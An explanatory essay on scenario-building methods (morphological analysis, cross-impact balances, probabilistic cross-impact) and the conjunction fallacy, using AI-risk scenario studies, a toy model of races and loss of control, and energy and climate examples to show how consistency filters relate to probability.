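Kempf (2015), in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, explains that checking pairs relies on the assumption that most inconsistent combinations contain an inconsistent pair. His example is a holiday with 16,200 possible versions, which he can check with 397 judgements. He calls one version inconsistent: a stay of a week or more in an all-inclusive hotel for under €500. That price is possible for a week in a tent or a weekend in the hotel, so the conflict arises only when all three parts are combined. Kempf suggests also checking selected triples, since checking all of them would be a lot of work. Nine factors with four outcomes each have 5,376 triples.

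### What surviving the filter does to a probability

Morphological analysis does not rank the combinations that pass the filter. The eight-scenario model in the previous section contains no impossible pair, so this method would keep all eight scenarios, although their probabilities range from 42.6% to 0.2%.

Suppose someone gave the deleted combinations a total probability of d, then became convinced that none of them can happen. They should divide the probability of each remaining combination by 1 − d, which makes all of them more probable by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. If they had already given the deleted combinations a probability of zero, they should change nothing.

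Counting the surviving combinations is a poor way to estimate their probabilities, because there is no good reason to treat them as equally probable. If all 108 combinations in the AI grid were equally probable, each would have a probability of 0.9%, and deleting 46 of them would raise the rest to 1.6%. But splitting "slow" into "stalled" and "slow" would add combinations with little progress without making little progress any more likely.

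The filter also tends to remove mixed futures. When each factor's outcomes run from low to high, Ritchey finds that the deletions cluster where one factor is high and the other low, leaving a band from low–low to high–high. For AI, the remaining scenarios could range from slow and safe to fast and dangerous, with few that are slow and dangerous.

He also warns about over-constrained grids. If two factors affect each other only through a third, a team that also marks them as directly incompatible counts the same link twice and may delete possible combinations. He says beginners easily do this because they think ahead to the indirect connection.

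### Five scenarios from 512 combinations

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations published the full stories of its five AI scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios are a plateau, dominance by a few large companies, diplomacy, an arms race, and a take-off in which AI improves itself rapidly. Each story runs year by year and splits into two endings.

The team started with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions. Centre for Future Generations staff then cut these to nine, looking for factors that were as causally independent of one another as possible. Each became a yes-or-no question:

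- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times faster?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Does anyone know how to align AI systems with their developers' goals once humans can no longer judge the systems' work?
- Is the best American developer less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
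- Are the weights of a very large model public, so that anyone can run it?
- Are the American and Chinese governments in an escalating race?
- Is there a binding international agreement that restricts the most advanced AI?

Nine such questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team checked pairs and triples of answers and discarded combinations that were "inconsistent, implausible, or irrelevant", often for more than one of these reasons. The team lists four exclusions, which together would leave 210 combinations, or 41%. The Government Office for Science kept almost the same share in 2023, 13 out of 32. Both shares are far above Ritchey's usual 1–10%.

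None of the four exclusions is a plain contradiction:

**A race without automated research.** The Centre thinks AI would not become a national security priority without very rapid gains from automated research. That is a reasonable empirical judgement, but governments can also race for a technology before it works because they expect it to.

The team left out the combination of public weights and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios.

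The Centre rules out combinations with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, because alignment matters less if AI cannot speed up research. But the world had neither while the team was working, so the rule, read literally, excludes a future in which neither thing changes. The Centre may have meant to merge these combinations with the ones in which alignment is solved.

**A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, with no international agreement.** This resembles the impossible triple in the small grid, but it is possible if the front-runner is Chinese. An American developer that is behind is also "less than 1 year ahead". So the rule removes the futures in which a Chinese developer is far in front. (The Centre defines the narrow lead in two conflicting ways, and this follows the definition in its list of factors.)

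The exclusions also change the mix of scenarios. AI speeds up research threefold in half of the 512 combinations, but in 168 of the 210 that remain (80%). Two of the four rules exclude only combinations without this speedup. A reader who took the remaining combinations as a fair sample of possible futures would conclude that automated research was very likely, when the team had only found the excluded futures less interesting or less plausible.

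Consistency had little influence on the later stages. The team grouped the surviving combinations into ten storylines by asking which differences would matter to a policymaker, and revised them with feedback from 20 experts. Some experts thought that an arms race might lead to long-lasting rivalry instead of open conflict, so the team wrote an ending for each. In one ending China invades Taiwan, although the team had earlier dropped a Taiwan crisis from its list of factors. The consistency of the nine answers is not evidence for or against such details.

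Writing the stories also brought back something close to a pair the filter had excluded, public weights without large-scale misuse. In "A Bright Winter", one ending of the plateau scenario, cheap open models are in wide use and no catastrophe follows. It is unclear whether those models are large enough for the exclusion to apply.

The Centre considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think through each possibility rather than focus on which was more probable. That was the right decision, because the procedure it used to select the scenarios produced nothing from which anyone could calculate a likelihood.

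### Fifteen million combinations and a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, produced likelihoods. They used 14 factors, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, who develops it and how strong international governance is. The factors had 47 outcomes in total, and the paper gives the number of combinations as 15,116,544.

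Morphological analysis usually relies on a small group of experts meeting in person, but Kilian and colleagues ran an anonymous survey. They approached universities and research groups that study AI risk, safety teams at AI companies, organisations concerned with existential risk, and published machine-learning researchers. They also recruited through online alignment forums and conferences. They received 79 surveys on how likely each outcome was and 42 on how much impact it would have, which many respondents found hard to judge. The researchers acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample.

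Respondents rated outcomes one at a time, so the researchers scored each pair by averaging the scores of its two parts. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive take-off, in which governments and companies actively pursue advanced AI, had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. By the conjunction rule, the pair's likelihood cannot be more than 0.51. It would be 0.28 if the two were independent, and these scores alone would allow anything from 0.06 to 0.51. The average of two unequal numbers is always higher than the lower one, so this method overstates the likelihood of every pair whose parts have different scores.

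The scores are also better read as ratings of how plausible each outcome sounds than as probabilities. Respondents gave 66% to advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years, 43% to over 40 years and 42% to under 20 years. The three scores add up to 151%, although only one of the outcomes can happen.

The consistency check seems to have done almost nothing. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair is an outcome matched with itself. After the check, 1,120 pairs remained, yet 47 outcomes form only 1,081 different pairs. The real sorting came from k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups points lying close together. It grouped pairs with similar scores for likelihood and impact, and the researchers developed four groups into futures:

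| Future | What happens | The researchers' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, and advanced AI takes over 40 years | Moderate likelihood, low impact |
| Accelerating Change | Technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt | One of the more plausible futures |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many modest AI systems interact and become hard to control | Moderate likelihood, low impact |
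| Emergence | A sudden take-off in a non-Western state during an arms race, within 20 years | Somewhat unlikely, very high impact |

So outcomes could end up in the same future because respondents had rated them similarly, whether or not one makes the other more likely. Respondents gave 50% or less to a fast take-off, to arrival within 20 years and to development in Asia, and all three are in "Emergence". None of the other three futures has a fast take-off, so none of the four has an American company leading one. That makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the four "span the universe of plausible futures".

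Kilian and colleagues also looked at which ratings rose and fell together. One cluster contained a fast take-off, an arms race, weak governance and a short timeline, and the other contained cooperation, strong governance and a long timeline. The clusters may reflect real connections between the outcomes, but they could equally come from pessimists rating all the bad outcomes high and optimists doing the same for the good ones.

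### Widening the set, and choosing for diversity

The method's defenders argue, with good reason, that the grid widens the range of futures people consider. A typical scenario workshop picks the two most uncertain factors and crosses them to get four stories. A grid makes the team look at combinations that nobody would have proposed. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, asks teams to keep an open mind about combinations that at first seem impossible, because some turn out to be new ideas. The grid also gives forecasters a complete list of combinations, provided that the outcomes of each factor cover every possibility.

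This argument supports the second step of the procedure, which creates the combinations, more than the later steps, which remove them. A team can also leave scenarios out for reasons unrelated to consistency. The Government Office for Science's first set, in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, deliberately included no largely benign or favourable scenario. The June 2026 update kept the method but added one, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Adding it did not make good outcomes more likely.

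Another approach is to choose scenarios that differ from one another. Both the Office and the Centre did this in their final stages, after filtering for consistency had left them with too many. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) makes this the main rule. The user of its program describes the actors, their goals and the conditions under which each event is possible, and sets a maximum number of events. The program then returns one chain of events for each different ending it can reach.

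The program still forbids contradictions. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' example of the 1973 oil crisis, an embargo cannot stay in force once the oil producers' cartel has split. But the program does not rank the chains of events by cost or likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage. They contrast this with morphological analysis and cross-impact balances, a related method that scores how strongly outcomes promote one another. Both methods return a final state without the events that lead to it.

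The researchers tested the program on relations between six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Each of the 15 pairs could be at war or at peace, which allows 32,768 combinations. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios, in which five different pairs went to war. Three wars broke out among these countries by January 2026, and all three were among those five. This is encouraging, but the researchers built the model after the wars had started, so it is not a test of forecasting. The program treats the eight scenarios as equally plausible, meaning only that each could happen, so somebody using it in 2021 would not have known which of the five wars to prepare for first.

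## Cross-impact balances: what a consistent scenario is and how likely it is

Morphological analysis checks whether two outcomes can occur together, while cross-impact analysis examines how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders the others. Cross-impact analysis began as a card game that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the 1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. As Roponen and Salo describe it, each card named an uncertain event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to find out whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the probabilities of other events changed.

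Some later methods kept the probabilities, but others dropped them, partly because critics objected to elaborate calculations based on rough expert judgements. Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in Stuttgart in 2001, uses no probabilities. Its test of consistency is stricter than that of morphological analysis, because every outcome in a scenario must be the one that the rest of the scenario supports most strongly.

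### Five people and one question

In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) explains the method with an example of five people forming opinions on a public question. Tom, Nancy, Ray, Helen and Max can each agree, be indifferent or disagree, which gives 243 combinations.

A cross-impact matrix records how each person's opinion affects everyone else's, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Tom thinks highly of Helen, so if Helen agrees, "Tom agrees" gets +3 and "Tom disagrees" gets −3. Helen pays no attention to Tom, so all the scores from Tom to Helen are zero. Ray likes to disagree with Max but also listens to Helen, who listens only to Ray. Max listens to Tom, but more to Nancy. Nancy listens to Max, and to Helen only when Helen agrees.

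To test a scenario, one adds up the scores that each possible opinion receives from the other four people. The sum is that opinion's impact score. Take the scenario in which Tom is indifferent, Ray and Helen agree, and Nancy and Max disagree. Helen's opinion gives +3 to "Tom agrees" and Max's gives −2, so its impact score is 1. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Person | Opinion in the scenario | Score for agreeing | Score for indifference | Score for disagreeing | Passes? |
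|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Indifferent | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Nancy | Disagrees | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Ray | Agrees | 5 | 0 | −5 | Yes |
| Helen | Agrees | 2 | 0 | −2 | Yes |
| Max | Disagrees | −2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

A scenario is consistent if no factor has an outcome with a higher impact score than the one the scenario gives it. Ties are allowed. In symbols:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every factor j and every outcome l

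Here zᵢ is the scenario's outcome for factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score from outcome k of factor i to outcome l of factor j. The scenario in the table fails because Tom and Nancy both have more reason to agree than to hold the opinions it gives them.

Moving each failing factor to its highest-scoring outcome may fix the problem or cause a new one. Weimer-Jehle calls repeated corrections of this kind succession. In the example, Tom and Nancy switch to agreeing. Max, who listens to both, then agrees too. Ray switches to disagreeing because Max agrees, Helen follows Ray, and Tom follows Helen. Now Nancy and Max agree, the other three disagree, and nobody has a reason to change, so the scenario is consistent. The only other consistent scenario among the 243 is the one in which everybody is indifferent.

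A succession ends in an attractor, which can be a single consistent scenario or a cycle of scenarios that repeats forever. An attractor's weight is the number of starting combinations that lead to it. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean a high probability, because the weight depends partly on the updating rule. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules, including one that corrects every failing factor at once and one that corrects only the worst. All four yield the same consistent scenarios, but they may produce different weights and cycles.

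### Testing the eight AI scenarios

We know the probabilities in the eight-scenario model above, so we can use it to see which scenarios the consistency test selects. In that model Fast, Race and Lost match one another, and so do Gradual, Agree and Held. Let each outcome give +1 to the outcomes that match it and −1 to those that don't.

In Fast–Race–Lost, every outcome gets +1 from each of the other two, for an impact score of 2, while its alternative gets −2. So the scenario is consistent, and so is Gradual–Agree–Held. In Gradual–Race–Held, Race gets −1 from Gradual and −1 from Held, while Agree would get +2. The test rejects it, and succession turns it into Gradual–Agree–Held. The total impact score in this table is the sum of the scores of a scenario's three outcomes:

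| Scenario | Probability | Total impact score | Succession leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual–Race–Held | 42.6% | −2 | Gradual–Agree–Held |
| Gradual–Agree–Held | 34.0% | 6 | Itself (consistent) |
| Fast–Race–Held | 10.6% | −2 | Fast–Race–Lost |
| Fast–Race–Lost | 4.7% | 6 | Itself (consistent) |
| Gradual–Race–Lost | 4.7% | −2 | Fast–Race–Lost |
| Fast–Agree–Held | 2.1% | −2 | Gradual–Agree–Held |
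| Gradual–Agree–Lost | 0.9% | −2 | Gradual–Agree–Held |
| Fast–Agree–Lost | 0.2% | −2 | Fast–Race–Lost |

The two consistent scenarios have the same total score and the same attractor weight (four starting combinations each), but one is seven times as probable as the other. The most probable scenario overall fails the consistency test. An analyst who treated the weights as probabilities would estimate a 50% chance of losing control, but the chance in the model is 10.6%.

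The scores wrongly leave out the base rates. These can go into the matrix as an extra factor with a single outcome, "background conditions", which gives points to the outcomes that are common to begin with. Weimer-Jehle's definitions allow factors with only one outcome.

The points have to be on the same scale as the other scores. In the model, a matching pair doubles a scenario's weight. When an outcome matches another factor and its alternative doesn't, the outcome gets +1 and the alternative −1, so a two-point difference corresponds to one doubling of the odds. The model's starting odds of 4 to 1 for Gradual against Fast are two doublings, so Gradual starts 4 points ahead. Race, at 5 to 1, starts 4.6 points ahead of Agree, and Held, at 9 to 1, starts 6.3 ahead of Lost.

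With these points included, only Gradual–Race–Held passes. Gradual–Agree–Held fails because Race scores −2 + 4.6 = 2.6, more than the 2 that Agree gets from its links. Fast–Race–Lost fails because Held scores −2 + 6.3 = 4.3, more than the 2 for Lost. All eight combinations now lead to Gradual–Race–Held, so its attractor weight is 100%, although its probability is only 42.6%.

### Consistency as a local peak of probability

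Weimer-Jehle proved a theorem that explains why the corrected test agrees with the most probable scenario. In a symmetric matrix, where any two outcomes affect each other equally strongly, the scenario with the highest total impact score is always consistent. Every consistent scenario is also a local maximum, meaning that changing any one outcome never raises the total.

The proof considers a failing factor that moves to its best outcome. The total rises by twice as much as the factor's own impact score, because the factor's influence on the others improves exactly as much as their influence on it. For example, changing Race to Agree in Gradual–Race–Held raises that factor's score from −2 to 2, leaving out base rates, and the total from −2 to 6. Each correction raises the total, which cannot rise forever, so correcting one factor at a time must end in a consistent scenario.

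The theorem is about scores, and Weimer-Jehle does not give them a probabilistic meaning, but one can be added. Suppose the difference between the impact scores of two outcomes of a factor measures the logarithm of the odds between them, given all the other factors, and that the matrix is symmetric and includes the base rates. Then a higher total score means a higher probability, and a scenario is consistent exactly when it is a local peak of probability, meaning that no change to a single factor would make it more probable. The eight-scenario model fits this interpretation exactly.

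This links consistency to probability, but only in a limited way. The most probable scenario is always consistent. A consistent scenario is at least as probable as every scenario that differs from it in one factor, but it can be much less probable than scenarios that differ in two or more. Suppose that each matching pair in the model quadrupled the weight instead of doubling it. Gradual–Agree–Held would have a probability of 63%, Gradual–Race–Held 20% and Fast–Race–Lost 9%. Fast–Race–Lost would then be consistent even with the base rates included, because it would be more probable than the three scenarios that differ from it in one factor. Gradual–Race–Held would be more than twice as probable as Fast–Race–Lost but inconsistent, because changing Race to Agree gives the more probable Gradual–Agree–Held.

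Under this interpretation, leaving out the base rates amounts to assuming that every outcome is equally common before the links are counted. Fast–Race–Lost and Gradual–Agree–Held would then each have a probability of 28.6%, and the other six scenarios would each have 7.1%.

The list of consistent scenarios does not depend on the overall strength of the influences, so it could not give probabilities even if base rates were included. Weimer-Jehle shows that multiplying every score in a matrix by the same positive number changes none of the consistent scenarios, cycles or attractor weights. Without base rates, Fast–Race–Lost and Gradual–Agree–Held are consistent whether a matching pair doubles the odds or raises them by 1%. If it raises them by only 1%, all eight scenarios would be almost equally probable.

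### When influence runs one way

Real cross-impact matrices are rarely symmetric, because experts score causal influence, which often runs in one direction. For example, Helen strongly affects Tom, but he does not affect her. In probability, however, the coherence ratio of two outcomes is the same in both directions.

Without symmetry, the scenario with the highest total score may be inconsistent. In the five-person example, the highest total is 12, for the scenario in which everybody agrees. That scenario is inconsistent because Ray wants to oppose Max. Two consistent scenarios have lower totals, 10 when only Nancy and Max agree and 2 when everybody is indifferent.

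The most probable scenario can fail too, even if every number in the matrix is right. Suppose, purely for illustration, that governments race with a probability of 60% and agree with a probability of 40%. If they race, AI safety standards are weak with a probability of 55%. If they agree, standards are strong with a probability of 90%. The four scenarios then have these probabilities:

- Race with weak standards: 33%
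- Race with strong standards: 27%
- Agree with strong standards: 36%
- Agree with weak standards: 4%

In this example, governments affect standards but standards do not affect governments, so what governments do depends only on the base rate, which favours a race. Given a race, weak standards are more likely. "Race with weak standards" is therefore the only consistent scenario, and the test rejects "agree with strong standards" even though it is more probable. A scenario writer who always chooses the most likely next event can also end up with the less probable scenario.

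Some matrices have no consistent scenario. Suppose strict regulation makes AI developers careful, careful developers lead governments to relax the rules, relaxed rules make developers careless, and careless developers bring strict regulation back. Each of the four combinations has one factor under pressure to change, so none is consistent and succession cycles through them endlessly. All four could still be reasonably probable at any given date. Weimer-Jehle calls a matrix like this antisymmetric, because each influence has an equal and opposite counterpart. He proves that every scenario in such a matrix has a total score of zero and that at most one can be consistent without a tie.

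### Three scenarios out of 324

Salo and colleagues criticise cross-impact balances for rejecting too many combinations of outcomes. In an example that Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, only three of 324 combinations are consistent. Salo and colleagues also construct two matrices with no consistent combinations, one with two factors and nine combinations, the other with three factors and 27. The larger matrix has none even though its outcomes run in order from low to high and its influences rise or fall steadily along that scale.

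Both matrices are hypothetical, and Salo and colleagues accept that the scores could be at fault instead of the test. A defender of the test can also reply that sometimes there should be no consistent scenario, as when regulators and developers keep reacting to each other. Weimer-Jehle proves that every matrix has at least one attractor, so a matrix with no consistent scenario still has one, but it is a cycle.

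The criticism is stronger when someone uses the results to estimate a risk, because the scenarios that fail the test account for part of that risk. In the eight-scenario model with the base rates included, the only consistent scenario is one in which developers keep control. An analyst who looked only at that scenario would miss the entire 10.6% chance that they lose control.

Users of the method generally present it as a way to explore how a system could behave. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes it as identifying "possible stable futures", and Weimer-Jehle writes of plausible configurations. On this view, a consistent scenario would tend to last because its parts sustain one another, while an inconsistent one is under pressure to change.

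This is a reasonable aim, but most readers of AI scenarios want to know what the world will be like in, say, 2030, when it may well be in an unstable state. Gradual–Race–Held is unstable if one considers only the links, but the scores contain no dates, so they can't show whether it would last two years or thirty.

The method's supporters also dispute that it narrows the range of futures. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) compares 16 studies of energy futures and collects what researchers had written about cross-impact balances. The usual alternative is a group discussion in which experts agree on a few storylines. The few studies that compare the two approaches seem to confirm that the method regularly finds futures the groups had overlooked. The list of consistent scenarios can also be long. One study of the German energy transition used 1,725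 scenarios for statistical analysis and described four in detail.

Their review, which predates the criticism by Salo and colleagues, acknowledges several weaknesses:

- A scenario that fails the test might still have been worth discussing.
- The scores reflect the worldviews of the people who fill in the matrix, and the formal procedure can hide this. A "consensus" score is sometimes only a majority vote or the view of whoever has the most power in the group.
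- The method scores pairs, so it is hard to include a third factor that changes how two others affect each other.

The worry about hidden worldviews seems especially serious for advanced AI, where experts disagree about the influences. One expert may think that rapid progress makes a loss of control much more likely. Another may expect rapid progress to also produce better safety tools. They would get different lists of consistent scenarios, and the disagreement would not be visible in either list. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues suggest analysing dissenting views separately when experts disagree like this.

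### Probabilities for every scenario

Salo and colleagues would rather keep all the scenarios and ask experts for probabilities. Since experts are seldom sure of exact numbers, they can give a range for each marginal probability and for each cross-impact multiplier, which is the coherence ratio of a pair of outcomes. A computer then searches for the highest and lowest total risk among all the probability distributions that fit these ranges. The system counts as safe if the highest risk is tolerable and as unsafe if the lowest is intolerable. Otherwise the analysts need more information.

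They try this on a planned nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using nine factors, such as earthquakes, water flow and the decay of the concrete, that form 1,152 scenarios. The risk is the probability that people receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold. When the experts' ranges cover only the marginal probabilities, the highest possible risk is 0.576. Adding multipliers for the factors that directly affect each other lowers it only to 0.571. Adding the judgement that six of the nine factors, the ones that no other factor affects, are almost independent of one another lowers it to 0.427. Salo and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the method and do not show whether the repository is safe. In this case, establishing which factors were not linked lowered the highest possible risk much more than describing the links, where scenario writers spend most of their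 effort.

Roponen and Salo calculate a single probability for each scenario instead of a range. Their example is Soisalo, an imaginary island that gets most of its electricity from imported gas and wants to switch to carbon-free sources. An outside observer estimates these marginal probabilities for 2060:

| Factor | Outcomes and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power per year | Under 1 TWh: 50%; 1–5 TWh: 30%; over 5 TWh: 20% |
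| Wind and solar power per year | Under 1 TWh: 30%; 1–4 TWh: 20%; 4–8 TWh: 30%; over 8 TWh: 20% |
| Energy storage | Under 10 GWh: 50%; 10–400 GWh: 40%; over 400 GWh: 10% |

There are 36 scenarios. The observer also estimates a multiplier for each pair of outcomes. For example, the island needs a limited amount of electricity, so having a lot of nuclear power makes it more likely to have little wind and solar power.

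Estimates that seem reasonable can break the rules of probability. When Roponen and Salo multiply out the observer's numbers for nuclear power and renewables, the joint probabilities add up to 101.4%. Their method therefore looks for the distribution that comes closest to the estimates. It starts with the marginal probabilities of one factor and adds the other factors one at a time. At each step it chooses the conditional probabilities that best fit the multipliers while matching the marginal probabilities exactly. The experts can then see which of their multipliers fit worst and revise them.

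The observer can also say that two factors have no direct bearing on each other. On Soisalo, storage matters because the output of wind and solar power varies. Once the observer knows how much wind and solar power there is, the amount of nuclear power gives no further information about storage, so the method can skip the multipliers for nuclear power and storage.

However, experts' judgements about pairs do not fully determine the scenarios' probabilities. Eleven factors with three outcomes each have 495 multipliers but 177,147 scenarios, so many distributions can fit the same multipliers equally well. Roponen and Salo's program tends to produce one that spreads the probability fairly evenly. Factors that enter early also have more influence on the result, so Roponen and Salo recommend starting with those that the others do not affect.

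Roponen and Salo applied the method to a problem of that size, the future of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces up to 2035. Experts gave marginal probabilities and scored the links on the scale from −3 to 3. Roponen and Salo converted these scores to multipliers of ⅓, ½, ⅔, 1, 1½, 2 and 3. Each step on the scale multiplies the probability by a roughly constant factor, which is close to the logarithmic reading of scores described above.

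Seven of the eleven factors, such as the cost of printing and the growth of the industry, were outside the armed forces' control. The most probable combination of these seven gave each its middle outcome and had a probability of 8.62%, compared with about 1.2% if the factors were independent. The links between the factors therefore made this scenario about seven times as probable, but it was still more than ten times as likely to be false as true.

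A calculation like this would let the writers of an AI scenario state how much of its probability comes from the base rates and how much from the links. The result would depend entirely on the experts' estimates, and there is no long record of races to build advanced AI to check them against. But readers could at least see the estimates and replace any they disagree with. The list of consistent scenarios from cross-impact balances doesn't let readers put in their own base rates.

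### A test on climate scenarios

The most prominent test of published scenarios with cross-impact balances comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and presented them as equally plausible. Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* describes checking this claim by breaking the storylines into parts and scoring how the parts affect one another.

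Some scenarios were more consistent than others. Some described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable or transitional situations. Futures with very high carbon emissions, possibly higher than those the IPCC had considered, were perfectly consistent and stayed so when Schweizer changed the scores. The IPCC's lowest-emission scenarios became much more consistent if global environmental policy had a stronger influence than Schweizer had first assumed. Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) reported in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* that the four main storylines varied widely in consistency and that the IPCC's set underrepresented carbon-intensive development.

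Schweizer noted that the finding fitted the latest observations, since global emissions had been following the highest rates the IPCC had considered. This is weak evidence that consistency can point to a likely future that experts have neglected. The emissions studies Schweizer cites appeared between 2006 and 2008, before the project was finished, so the trend was already known and the result did not predict it. A decade is also a short part of a scenario that runs to 2100. Emissions then grew much more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s, although carbon-intensive development was no less consistent than before.

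The test did find a consistent type of future that was missing or nearly missing from the IPCC's set, and the storyline writers could have considered it whatever its probability. That result is useful even if consistent scenarios aren't likely.

### Simulated experts and random shocks

Filling in a large matrix takes a lot of expert time. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do this in a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The model simulated a panel of five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. The panel was told to argue, record dissent and avoid agreeing too quickly, but it had to settle on one answer for each item. It chose 15 factors with three outcomes each, which form over 14 million combinations, and scored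 how the factors influence each other. Readers can look up the reasons for any score in the transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words.

The panel also rates its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. The researchers then run the analysis many times, drawing the scores at random from around the panel's values each time. Scores with low confidence vary more, and all scores vary more for later years. Each run moves from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps and produces one sequence of scenarios.

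Ross and Ross add two kinds of random shock. Structural shocks change the scores in the matrix, to test whether a scenario would remain consistent if the influences differed from what the panel thought. They measure a scenario's robustness as the share of runs in which it does. Dynamic shocks change the impact scores during succession and can last for several periods, like a disturbance that pushes a closely balanced factor from one outcome to another.

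Robustness is useful because it shows whether a result depends on a few doubtful scores, but it is not a probability. If structural shocks of the size they used were applied to the eight AI scenarios, scored without base rates, Fast–Race–Lost would stay consistent in practically every run, because each of its outcomes beats the alternative by 4 points and the shocks would typically change that margin by less than 1 point. Its robustness would be close to 100%, but its probability in the model is 4.7%. Random changes to the scores cannot make up for a base rate that is missing from all of them.

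The simulated panel's five opinions also aren't independent. One model produces them all, so agreement among them adds little evidence. Ross and Ross mention that several different models could play the experts instead, which would help somewhat, though models trained on similar text may share the same errors.

They caution that a scenario can pass the consistency test without being a fully coherent story. They also note that the method, even with shocks, looks for states in which a system settles and does not model a break that changes the influences themselves. That simplification may be tolerable for Germany's power grid. But scenarios in which AI begins to automate AI research are largely about such a break, and scores for how companies and governments influence each other today may no longer hold after it.

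## The conjunction fallacy: judging a detailed story likelier than its parts

Cross-impact methods assign numbers to the links between a scenario's parts. Most readers instead form an impression of how likely the story is, and that impression can break the conjunction rule by making the whole story seem more probable than one of the events in it. Tversky and Kahneman began testing this in 1974, and researchers still argue over the experiments in their 1983 paper.

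### Linda the bank teller

The best known of these experiments describes an imaginary woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Students ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

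In the between-group version, some students got a list that included "Linda is a bank teller", and others got a list that instead included "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". In the direct version, everybody got both statements. Tversky and Kahneman expected people who saw both to notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the average rankings were almost the same in the two versions. When students saw both, 89% of those without statistical training ranked the longer statement as more probable, as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

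To make the rule harder to miss, they then gave 142 undergraduates only the two statements, and 85% chose the longer one as more probable. When the question was which statement to bet on, 56% still chose the longer one. Fewer than half made the error only among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated the two statements on a nine-point scale, and 36% of that group still made it.

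When people knew only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. The error therefore depends on how well the added detail fits what people already know about her.

### Forecasts with and without a cause

Other experiments in the paper are closer to a risk scenario. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul took part in one. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. In a similar study, 245 Canadian undergraduates judged a flood with or without an earthquake to cause it. The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that suits very small numbers:

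| Event | Stated cause | Judges | Event alone | Event with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The Polish case looks most like a scenario about losing control of AI. The event is rare and has no useful track record, it depends on what rival governments do, and the judges were experts. It also had the largest effect, with forecasters giving the longer version more than three times the probability of the shorter one. The flood is more like a natural hazard, for which people have some idea of a base rate. The Linda case is the least similar, because being a feminist doesn't cause anyone to become a bank teller.

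### Why a stated cause raises the estimate

Tversky and Kahneman ran two experiments that varied the link between two events while keeping each event equally probable. They told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random from the men of British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer answer was wrongly chosen by 58%. For another 90 students, the longer answer was that Mr F. had had a heart attack and that Mr G., an unrelated man, was over 55. The error rate halved to 29%.

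This comes close to an experiment on internal consistency, because it removed the link between the parts without changing their marginal probabilities, and the errors fell by half. A clash between the parts also makes the error less likely. Few people made it about a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby. So when a scenario team deletes the combinations that clash, it removes those that readers would have doubted anyway and keeps those whose probability readers tend to overestimate.

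Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are to happen, and that the first judgment raises their estimate of the second. For example, a Russian invasion of Poland would have made a diplomatic break quite likely, which may have raised people's estimates that both would happen. Similarly, a reader's estimate of how likely an AI race is to lead to a loss of control may raise their estimate that both will happen.

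However, people don't simply swap one question for the other. Students who made the error in a percentage version of the heart attack problem estimated on average that 45% of the men surveyed were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Another group estimated the share of men over 55 who had had one, and their average was 59%.

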